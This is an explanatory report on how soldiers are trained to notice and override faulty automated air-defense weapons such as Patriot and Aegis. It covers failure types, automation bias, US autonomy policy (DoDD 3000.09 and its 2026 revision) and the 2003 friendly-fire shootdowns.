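# Training Soldiers to Recognize and Override Faulty Autonomous Systems

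## Supervising an automated weapon and the ways it can fail

Many modern weapons can find, track and fire on targets with little human help. Armed forces usually keep a human operator at the controls, whose job includes noticing when the machine is wrong and stopping it. Air defense has some of the longest experience with this arrangement. The US Army fielded its Patriot missile system in 1984. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot and other Army air defense systems for more than 35 years, counts it among the first American tactical weapons able to use lethal force with minimal human oversight (*Patriot Wars*, 2017).

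A Patriot battery defends against aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Three soldiers control its fire from a shelter mounted on a five-ton truck, according to White's *Patriot Missile Soldiers maintain, train to isolate air threats*. They assess each track, the radar's record of one moving object, and judge whether they may engage it. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes their roles. The tactical control officer, typically a lieutenant or warrant officer, decides whether to fire. The tactical control assistant, normally a sergeant, switches the launchers from "standby" to "operate" and presses the "engage" switch. A communications operator handles reports and logs critical actions. Graves and his colleagues also observed crews and once found a private routinely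 filling the sergeant's position.

The role of these three people in an engagement depends on whether the system is set to semi-automatic or automatic mode. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies tracks and supports the engagement, but an operator must authorize the system to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode. Hawley accepts that some attacks require automatic mode, because a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm people who had to approve every shot. *Patriot Wars* criticizes the mode for being close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence the computer's engagement logic once it is running.

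If the crew does nothing in semi-automatic mode, the weapon does not fire, which spares a friendly aircraft but also lets a real missile through. In automatic mode, it fires at whatever the computer has classified as a threat unless the crew intervenes. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, a paper for NATO's air power center, Cowen and Williams (2021) call the first mode "management by consent" and the second "management by exception".

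### Supervisory control and the four steps of an intervention

Engineers call the crew's role supervisory control, in which the machine does the task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. The idea goes back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who was thinking about spacecraft too far away to steer directly from the ground. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) applied it to air defense in *The Human Side of Automation*. They explain that a supervisor no longer handles the process directly, but gives commands to a computer and learns from the same computer how things are going. If the computer has the situation wrong, the supervisor is easily misled too.

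Sheridan also drew up a ten-level scale of automation. At level one the computer offers no help. At levels two to four it offers a complete set of options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. At level ten it acts alone and ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds roughly to level five and its automatic mode to level six. Military writers often call level five "human in the loop" and level six "human on the loop".

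To override an automated weapon, a crew must do four things, and it can fail at any of them. Suppose a friendly transport plane is flying home and the computer has marked it as hostile.

1. Notice that something is wrong. An operator sees that the "hostile" aircraft is flying slowly along a route that friendly planes use.
2. Work out what is wrong. The operator checks the aircraft's response to IFF (identification friend or foe, the radio query and reply by which forces recognize their own aircraft), asks headquarters which flights are due, and concludes that the label is false.
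3. Decide to intervene. Someone with the authority to do so must prefer this conclusion to the computer's and accept the risk that the plane is hostile after all. That person may sit outside the shelter, since a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries and an Air Force authority controls permission to engage.
4. Make the intervention take effect. The crew must give the right command, the system must accept it, and the command must reach the launcher or the missile before the missile reaches the plane.

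An override is any human act that rejects, halts or replaces what the system is doing, such as refusing a recommendation or aborting a missile in flight. In semi-automatic mode, the last step takes almost no effort because the crew only has to withhold its approval. In automatic mode, the system launches unless the crew completes all four steps.

A crew must complete every step to stop a wrong engagement, so the probabilities of completing each step multiply. If a crew completed each of the four steps nine times in ten, given that it had completed the one before, it would stop about two-thirds of wrong engagements (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66). Strength at one step cannot make up for weakness at another. A crew that notices every error but whose abort command arrives too late half the time will stop at most half of the wrong engagements.

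Official definitions tend to focus on the final step, intervention. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs autonomy in weapons, describes an "operator-supervised" weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements before unacceptable levels of damage occur. This is a property of the equipment, so a weapon can have it even if its crew never notices that anything is wrong.

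### Five kinds of failure

The directive defines failure broadly, as an actual or perceived loss of intended function or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include coding errors, malfunctions, jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Researchers disagree on how to classify such varied failures. One scheme groups automation failures by their visible symptoms, to help trainers write scenarios, while van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a complementary one based on how people and machines interact. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, finds the concept of automation failure limited once the boundaries of "the system" expand. For an operator at a console, the most useful thing to know is where the fault lies, because the location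 largely determines whether an alarm will sound.

Hardware or software can break. If a radar's cooling pump seizes, for example, the transmitter shuts down and a fault light comes on. This is the kind of failure most likely to trigger a warning, since engineers know which parts tend to fail and can put sensors on them. But automation can hide a breakdown by compensating for it. Cowen and Williams give the example of an unmanned boat with seaweed in its propeller. The software raises engine power to hold the boat's position, so nothing seems wrong until the engine reaches its limit. They recommend "graceful degradation", in which the software alerts its supervisors that it is compensating and hands back control in stages.

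A system that is working properly can also receive bad input from a sensor or data link. If a ground crew loads yesterday's codes into a friendly jet's IFF transponder, the battery's query gets no valid reply, and the computer correctly registers an aircraft that has failed to identify itself. A dead data link usually triggers a warning, but false data on a working link looks like any other data. Jamming often leaves visible traces on a radar screen, whereas an enemy who uses decoys or spoofing (sending counterfeit signals) is trying to make false input look normal.

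Automated weapons can also be brittle, meaning they tend to fail in unusual or ambiguous situations they were not built for. For example, a research balloon bursts at high altitude and its instrument package falls to earth. The computer has categories for aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, and it classifies the package as a ballistic missile because that best fits the steep, fast fall. The screen shows the same symbol it would use for a real missile, and no alarm sounds because the classification meets the program's criteria. Hawley considers Patriot's automatic mode brittle because its engagement logic came from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, while Patriot works in lower, far more cluttered airspace.

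Newer systems that use machine learning raise the same worry. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests that designers ask whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the conditions a system was designed for, and whether a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. An operator might spot the second problem when a label keeps flickering between two categories. A wrong label that stays steady is harder to doubt, and Larwood and colleagues note that AI systems routinely lack techniques for expressing how uncertain an output is.

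Sometimes the operator misunderstands the mode. Suppose the night shift leaves a station in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and semi-automatic mode for aircraft. The officer who takes over in the morning believes that every launch needs approval. A missile track appears, and while the officer is phoning headquarters to ask about it, an interceptor launches. The equipment worked correctly and the display showed the mode, but the officer lacked mode awareness, which means knowing what state the system is in and what it will do next. Hawley describes a real order that went wrong in much the same way before one of the Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), which draws its examples from airliner cockpits, argues that the display must make the automation's state and behavior clear to the crew, including when the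 automation "performs as designed" and an accident still follows.

In the last kind of failure, the system works as designed and its users understand it, but it does something its commander did not intend. For example, a commander might order a battery to engage any unidentified aircraft that flies low across a certain line, and a medical helicopter without a flight plan might then cross it. If the battery engages the helicopter, the sensor, software and crew have all followed the rule, but the commander did not anticipate such a flight when setting it. The Department of Defense calls this an "unintended engagement", a term that covers force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. When the victims are one's own or allied forces, it is usually called fratricide, or friendly fire.

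Broken equipment and dead links tend to trigger alarms, while the other failures mostly look like normal operation. An alarm compares a measurement with a limit chosen in advance, so it covers only the faults that somebody foresaw. To catch the rest, the crew has to find clues from sources other than the machine's displays, such as a flight schedule, a voice on the radio or a memory of what the software tends to mislabel. The phrase "recognize a faulty system" can also mislead, because in several of these examples the operator has to recognize that a system with no malfunction is about to do the wrong thing.

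### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants, leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows wrong advice, for example by approving a shot at the falling balloon package because the screen labels it a missile. In an omission error, the operator fails to act because the system gave no alert, for example when a real attacker crosses the sky without a warning symbol and nobody checks it. Most failures trigger no alarm, so a crew that waits for alarms is especially prone to omission errors.

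The opposite fault is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a system's advice when it should be followed. With an automated weapon, it leads to mistaken overrides, in which operators override a system that was right. These can kill as many people as an unstopped error, since a crew that wrongly aborts an interceptor lets the incoming warhead through. Hawley treats this under-trust as the counterpart of over-trust, with operators supervising so tightly that the system never gets the latitude it needs to respond to the attack. Training that only taught soldiers to be suspicious would make mistaken overrides more likely.

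The aim is calibrated trust, which means trusting the system as much as its reliability in the current situation warrants. A crew might have good reason to trust the computer on ballistic missiles in an empty sky but to doubt it on a crowded evening near an airport, so the crew needs to know which situation it is in. Larwood and colleagues use an invented example to show how the same defect can lead to too little trust or too much. An AI recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers, who cannot make sense of them in the time they have. Some controllers may stop reading the recommendations, while others may accept them without understanding them.

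Deskilling, a slower process, is the loss of a skill, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine normally does the work. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's remark that early automated systems may have been "riding on the skills" of people who had once done the job by hand. Soldiers who join after the automation arrives lack that experience. Deskilling most directly threatens the second step of an intervention, because an operator who has never classified tracks unaided has little basis for judging the computer's classification.

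### Weapons that select targets and systems that advise

American policy classifies weapons mainly by whether the weapon or an operator selects the targets. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. By these definitions, Patriot is semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in automatic mode.

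Some systems that could operate autonomously are also semi-autonomous only because doctrine makes them so, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The Altius drone, for example, can fly a whole mission by itself, but its maker has said that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The article also notes that the two best-known standards for the human role remain unsettled. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which has no agreed definition. International debate more often refers to meaningful human control, the contested standard that people must have enough understanding, time and power to govern a weapon's use of force.

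An advisory system sorts images, ranks threats or proposes a plan but does not fire. A person then acts on the advice or ignores it, which places the system at levels two to four on Sheridan's scale. The line between advisory systems and weapons is getting harder to draw. *Defining Autonomy*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets is part of the weapon, regardless of what delivers the explosive. A person who quickly approves a long list of computer-selected targets may in effect be supervising an automated weapon. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, citing AI's rapid advance.

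This distinction matters because much of the research on how people handle faulty machines uses advisory systems, which are far easier to study in a laboratory than a missile battery. The findings apply best to semi-automatic mode, where a person also approves or rejects a machine's judgment and so has to notice, diagnose and decide in much the same way.

Findings from studies of advisory systems carry over less well to automatic mode. Advice prompts a person to pay attention, while the supervisor of an automatic weapon may have to spot the critical moment after hours in which nothing happens. Ignoring advice is enough to override it, but a supervisor who does nothing lets the weapon fire. Rejecting advice also takes effect at once, so these studies provide almost no evidence about the last step of an override, when a command must take effect in time on a machine already in motion. These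 differences make the advisory task easier, so error rates measured on it are more likely to understate the difficulty of supervising an automatic weapon than to exaggerate it. The main reason they might exaggerate it is that many laboratory volunteers are novices, and a practiced crew may do better.

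## The case for trained operators as a safeguard

American policy is based on the premise that a well-designed weapon and trained operators together keep the use of force under human judgment, even when nobody approves each shot. Many allied governments take much the same position.

The argument starts with the judgment people exercise long before a weapon fires. They choose what it may attack, test it, write the rules for its use, and decide where and when to switch it on. A captain who sets a ship's firing rules the day before an attack has hours to think about airliner routes and friendly patrols, while a sailor approving shots during the attack may have seconds. Requiring a person to approve every shot would mean making the decision in those seconds.

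The operator does not have to be perfect, because the crew is one safeguard alongside testing, legal review and limits on where and for how long the weapon may operate. Suppose testing has brought a system down to 2 wrong engagements in every 1,000. A crew that stops one of the two halves the number of wrong engagements. If it also stops 1 percent of the 998 correct engagements, however, it lets about ten real attackers through for the one wrong engagement it prevents. The case for trained operators therefore depends on training them to tell wrong engagements from right ones, because a crew that cannot do so can do more harm than good.

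### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has clauses relevant to all four steps of an override, although its definition of an "operator-supervised" weapon concerns only the last.

To help trained operators notice a problem, the interface must be easy for them to understand and give clear feedback on the system's status. It should also show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will handle. Such a display might have saved the officer in the earlier example, who believed that every launch needed approval.

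To help operators work out what is wrong with a faulty system, the armed services must set up training, tactics and procedures, and review them periodically. Operators and commanders should understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

To decide whether to intervene, operators need to know the rules as well as the machine. The services must certify that operators are trained in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures, so that they can exercise appropriate judgment and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when forces may fire).

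For the last step, operators need clear procedures for turning the system's functions on and off. The weapon must stay within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

The directive also requires commanders to use a weapon in ways consistent with its testing, certification and operator training. For example, if a crew has trained only to supervise automatic fire against ballistic missiles, its commander should not order it to supervise automatic fire against aircraft.

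Most of this dates from 2012, when the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* included a nearly identical certification clause. The 2023 revision added the line about showing who does what and a requirement that relevant personnel be able to understand, audit and explain the technology and its data sources. The second requirement is hard to meet with the newest software. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive, notes that deep learning systems often have problems with transparency and explainability.

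The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated, but the 2023 revision also relaxed this requirement, so that they need only "provide sufficient confidence" that the weapons will. The new wording is more realistic, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but it leaves officials to judge how much confidence is enough.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that advocates and experts thought the revision mainly made a vague review process workable, adding a flowchart and a new working group but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not radically changed and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

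The weakest point in relying on operators to catch errors is that the services certify that operators have had the training, not that they can recognize a wrong engagement. The directive does not require crews to practice on a system that is making errors. It also sets no share of errors they must catch and no interval after which they must requalify. A service could comply with either a demanding program of simulated failures or a short course and a signature.

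One clause does require three senior officials to verify, before the military fields an autonomous weapon, that its interface, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgment. But it exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. Patriot's automatic mode and its naval equivalent appear to qualify. The military services that use them must still test them and certify their operators, but the three officials do not have to check the results. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

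The directive excludes some systems, including cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already covered cyber systems. The exclusion of non-weapons may matter more for training. If targeting software counts as an advisory tool, the directive does not require anyone to certify the analysts who approve the software's suggestions. This lends practical support to CSIS's argument that such software belongs in the definition of a weapon.

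### Why the policy speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon.

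The directive was meant to allow weapons such as homing missiles, some of which find their target only after launch. A pilot picks out a group of enemy vehicles and fires toward it, and the missile's seeker later switches on and locks onto one of them without anyone approving the lock. The directive still counts this as a semi-autonomous weapon, provided that tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. Training protects people here by teaching pilots to aim and time the shot carefully, since they may have no way to intervene afterward.

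The other main reason is defense against massed attack. Requiring consent for every shot would rule out Patriot's automatic mode in the situation it exists for. The same trade-off is explicit in the directive's definition of failure, which describes minimizing failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets."

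If the appropriate level depends on context, outsiders have trouble showing that a given weapon or training course falls short of it. Critics who want a firmer standard include a growing number of governments, which are calling for regulation or a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

Many US allies have accepted the same general approach. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding commitments that more than 50 states have since endorsed. Under its training clause, states should train personnel who use military AI or approve its use to understand the systems' capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgments that fit the context, and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration is more specific on this point than Directive 3000.09,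 which never mentions automation bias, but it leaves each state to decide what training would achieve this and how to check that it has worked.

### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it must follow the memorandum's wider policy that such systems be reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed," which largely matches the four steps of an override.

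As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no revised directive could be found in public. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it. The January 2023 version remains the latest available, and what the revision will require of training is unknown.

A separate training order in the memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, or until early October, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum should teach relevant personnel to use AI systems in line with official guidance and keep them up to date on the capabilities and limitations of the most advanced AI. This is general literacy for a very large workforce. The order does not cover practicing on a system that has gone wrong or taking control of a particular weapon.

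The annual defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, it would also require autonomous weapons to have a means of intervening or terminating, fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control, and adequate monitoring data for the people in charge. Another provision would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could give trainers real cases to build exercises on. A separate section would have the Pentagon assess how using AI affects whether troops keep essential skills. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate rules would reach final passage.

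Liang also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut two-thirds from the proposed budget of the office that oversees operational testing. The case for trained operators depends on testing to remove most of the machine's errors first, so that the crew has a manageable number to catch. Weaker testing would leave the crew with more errors to catch and trainers with less information about where the system tends to fail.

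On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, mainly to speed up the military's adoption of drones and other robotic systems. He promised new job specialties in each service and "career paths for a new generation of autonomous warfighters" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A November 30 planning memo set December 4 as the date for directing the services on career fields in robotics, and October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Dedicated careers could help, since people who spend years with one kind of system have more chances to see it fail. But neither account describes any training in recognizing or overriding a faulty system, and the memo's mission statement is about building and sustaining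 large numbers of affordable unmanned systems.

The Senate committee's bill would make a robotics command formally responsible for joint training and doctrine. CSIS, which favors moving quickly toward autonomy, wants the military to build it into training and exercises from the first day, so that tactics develop alongside the technology. It also recommends systematic analysis after each mission to learn how a system behaves and where it fails. Crews would need that information to know when to doubt the system.

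### The Navy's Aegis system as practical evidence

Supporters of this approach can point to Aegis, a shipboard system that the US Navy has operated for decades. It tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors toward them, and like Patriot, it can fire without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares how the Navy runs Aegis with how the Army ran Patriot. Because the two systems work in very similar ways, the comparison gives some insight into how much depends on the organization operating them.

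An Aegis crew controls the automation through preset rules that the Navy calls doctrines. One doctrine sends an IFF query to any aircraft within a chosen area. Another labels tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile according to their location, speed, course and IFF reply, and a third removes likely clutter, such as weather, from the display. The crew can activate these separately or together. Of the two doctrines for firing, "Auto SM" identifies threatening targets and prompts the crew to engage them manually, much like Patriot's semi-automatic mode. "Auto-Special" fires at anything that meets set parameters unless someone stops it, like Patriot's automatic mode.

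Preset rules put the policy's central idea into practice because people make the important judgments before the attack. For example, a ship near a busy air corridor could limit automatic fire to very fast, low tracks coming from a hostile coast. Choosing those parameters forces the ship's leaders to think about which situations they trust the computer to handle. An operator who knows the parameters is also more likely to predict what the system will do next.

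The Navy also assigns more people to identifying each track. In an Aegis air engagement, several qualified sailors, both officers and enlisted, help identify a single track, and they can do the work by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. This lets them check the computer's label. They can also practice classifying tracks themselves, which should slow deskilling.

Kahn and colleagues describe a culture that teaches sailors to doubt their equipment. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that the IFF equipment may well be "functioning improperly" and advises having as many air units as possible look at a contact that fails to reply. It calls training "a never-ending process" and places responsibility on the people standing watch. But the same passage tells the crew to assume that the contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. Even a crew trained to be skeptical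 would put a friendly jet with a broken transponder in great danger by following this advice.

Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, on the grounds that ballistic missiles leave very little time for decisions. Critics described the training as rote drills that gave crews little practice in judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War encouraged crews to trust it. In 2003 Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which left the decision to an operator, and the operator confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. This is their best evidence that the organization matters.

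### Whether training made the difference

The comparison makes it plausible that training matters, but it cannot show how much, because the Army and the Navy also differed in the default mode, the number of people who examined each track and how finely a crew could adjust the automation. Their tasks differed too, since a battery guarding a fixed site against ballistic missiles may face shorter deadlines and different air traffic from a ship at sea. Any of these could account for a difference in results. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot shootdowns and blamed them on a chain of human and machine failures, including faults in the system's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software. Either better training or a better display might have prevented them.

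The evidence about Aegis is also thin. It comes largely from the 1991 manual and a 2003 master's thesis on simulating an Aegis crew. The manual shows what the Navy wanted its sailors to do, but crews under pressure may have acted differently. Kahn and colleagues list certification among the choices that shape how far people rely on a machine, but do not describe what an Aegis crew must do to earn it, how often crews fail, or whether the tests include a system that is wrong. They say equally little about how closely captains supervise the doctrines on their own ships. Certification and command attention may well be strengths of the Navy's approach, but the study does not measure either.

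It is also unclear whether Aegis crews made fewer mistakes. The two records cannot be compared without knowing how many tracks each force assessed, in what conditions, and how often its operators caught an error or stopped a correct engagement. The study does not include these figures. Patriot's two shootdowns happened during a few weeks of intense combat, while Aegis ships have spent many years on patrols in which they seldom fired at anything. Aegis cruisers have also shot down aircraft by mistake. USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, and USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet in December 2024, a month after the study appeared.

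Kahn and colleagues find that organizations can reduce automation bias through their policies and training, but that accidents remain possible, especially under stress. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give crews different training but the same equipment, staffing and rules, then present them with a mix of correct and incorrect engagements. They would then compare how many incorrect engagements each group stopped and how many correct ones it stopped by mistake.

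## The case for deeper training, from the Patriot missile crews

John Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory argue that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, and that armies don't train soldiers to that level. They share the official aim of keeping soldiers in charge of firing decisions, but they doubt that the US Army's short courses and certificates achieve it. A crew that cannot judge the computer's decisions can only accept them. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

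Their main evidence comes from two accidents in 2003. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The laboratory's team spent that summer and fall reading investigation documents, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train. Hawley had been expecting such accidents. He had written an unpublished paper on how people handle automation in 1992, while urging the Army to be cautious with Patriot's automatic mode. A warrant officer from the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. The correct forecast counts in favor of his explanation, but he had also held the theory for more than a decade before he examined the evidence.

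### The two shootdowns of 2003

Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. They shot down no friendly aircraft, but there were anecdotal reports of close calls. Afterward the Army put less experienced soldiers in its crews and gave them less training. Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's program for fitting equipment to its users, reports that knowledge of these errors never reached the crews' training or procedures, and that Patriot's culture still emphasized "trusting the system without question".

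The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado. A Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, and the rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defense. They had less than ten seconds to decide. To spare the jet, they would have had to doubt the classification, check it and hold their fire at the risk of losing their own radar. The Army had let crews go on believing that the computer would not confuse an aircraft with a missile, so they had little reason to doubt it.

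After this accident, commanders apparently wanted a second look before any launch. They had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the computer in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would leave until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The second shootdown, of a US Navy F-18, happened under this arrangement. Hawley describes the sequence:

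1. Electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a ballistic missile track where there was no missile.
2. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted the batteries prepared to fire and did not mean to start an engagement.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.
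4. Once the launchers returned to ready status, the first available one fired automatically.
5. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its own seeker and looked for the ballistic missile. It found the F-18, which happened to be nearby, and destroyed it.

Hawley doubts that the soldiers who fired could be sure what their missile had hit. His shorter accounts list the jet as misclassified, but this version describes an error that would have been harder to catch. If the computer had mislabeled an aircraft, the crew might have noticed its speed or checked its IFF reply. In this version the track corresponded to nothing, so the crew would have had to ask whether the supposed missile existed, for instance by checking whether another radar detected it.

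The standby arrangement was an attempt to restore human control, but it created a hidden danger. When a battery in automatic mode had already selected a target, a command that sounded like an order to prepare was in effect permission to fire. Anyone who gave the command had to remember which mode batteries in other locations were in. Better training might have helped the director remember this, but so might a warning on the display or a different name for the command.

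### Blame, and the 18 percent figure

An Army board of inquiry later recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to terminate the engagement. The board found that enough evidence had been available after launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted and called the finding an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once one knows it. In his view, the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do, in a command climate that rewarded it.

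The disagreement is about what "available" means. Investigators who know that the target was false can pick out the clues that pointed to it. The director had to find the same clues among many others, just after an unintended launch and before the interceptor arrived. Hawley does not give the flight time or describe what the displays showed, so we cannot tell from his account whether an abort was realistic. His objection does not depend entirely on that, because if the training and the standby arrangement made the mistake likely, punishing one officer would leave the next in much the same position.

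US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and two shot down friendly aircraft, which is the source of the 18 percent figure that appears throughout the laboratory's reports. General Vane considered this rate unacceptable. Because the rate covers only engagements, it leaves out every friendly aircraft that crews tracked and correctly left alone, and it cannot be used to work out how often crews misjudged a track.

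Eleven engagements are also too few to give a precise error rate. If they had been independent and equally likely to go wrong, two errors in eleven would be compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. They were not independent, because the first accident changed how units operated before the second. The figure shows that wrong engagements were a serious problem in this war, but it is a poor basis for predicting the next war.

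The Air Force, which controls Patriot's operations, responded by withdrawing the units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. The controlling authority now had to approve each engagement. That would have prevented a repeat of either accident if the controllers judged correctly, but a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval. Hawley says the decision took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily no more missiles came. He reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

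### Why supervision takes more expertise

The laboratory traced the accidents to decisions made years earlier. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the remaining work to the operators, without establishing whether people could do it. They knew that the computer sometimes misclassified tracks and assumed that the crew would compensate. Part of Patriot's safety case depended on that assumption for about two decades, but according to Hawley, no test ever verified it.

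Hawley also criticizes his own profession. When an officer asked how 20 years of human-factors work on Patriot had missed these problems, he reviewed the old assessments and found that they had mostly dealt with controls, displays and symbols. When tests did reveal human errors, officials often dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain why the work that automation leaves to operators is hard. The Army introduces automation because it can do a job better than people, then expects people to recognize when it is doing it badly. The machine handles the routine cases and the operator handles the unusual ones. To judge those, the operator has to understand both the air battle and how the computer reached its answer. Deskilling leaves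 the operator with less experience to draw on.

Short deadlines make this worse. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) draws on the psychologist Gary Klein's research into how experts decide under pressure. Experts usually notice cues, recognize a familiar pattern, recall what worked before and quickly imagine how it would play out, rather than listing options and weighing them. A crew member who has seen false tracks caused by interference might recognize another in a few seconds, while one who has only read about them would have to reason it out. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds for the whole decision.

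Patriot training did little to build this kind of recognition. The board of inquiry criticized it for emphasizing "rote drills" over "the exercise of high-level judgment". Drills suit tasks with a fixed sequence, such as setting up the equipment after a move. The Army taught the air battle in much the same way, so crews learned which buttons to press, in what order and how fast. A crew could complete every step correctly without knowing whether the target was real. Crews that did well in the drills also came to believe they were ready for combat.

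The Army's standards had the same weakness. The Army assesses Patriot crews on "tables", groups of progressively harder tasks, and Table VIII is the entry-level standard for a crew. Soldiers told the laboratory that passing it amounted to a "learners permit". The board was referring to this standard when it called the system "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley and Mares therefore distinguish between a certified crew, which has passed the required tests, and a qualified one, which can handle a battle in which things are not as they appear. Directive 3000.09 requires the services only to certify crews in this sense.

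Because the board's reports were classified and Hawley quotes extracts from them, it is hard to check how much of his wider diagnosis the board shared. On training, at least, he has support from outside the laboratory. The Defense Science Board, in unclassified extracts from its own classified review, recommended that crews train on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises."

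### The laboratory's training program

Hawley and his colleagues want training in two stages. In the first, soldiers learn the equipment and practice ordinary air battles with few ambiguities until they can fight them reliably as a crew. The laboratory calls this routine expertise. The second stage develops adaptive expertise, the ability to recognize an unusual situation and switch from following procedure to solving a problem. Trainers make the scenarios steadily stranger and harder. One might contain a false track, and another a friendly aircraft that fails to answer an IFF query. The crew would not know in advance which problem to expect, or whether there would be one.

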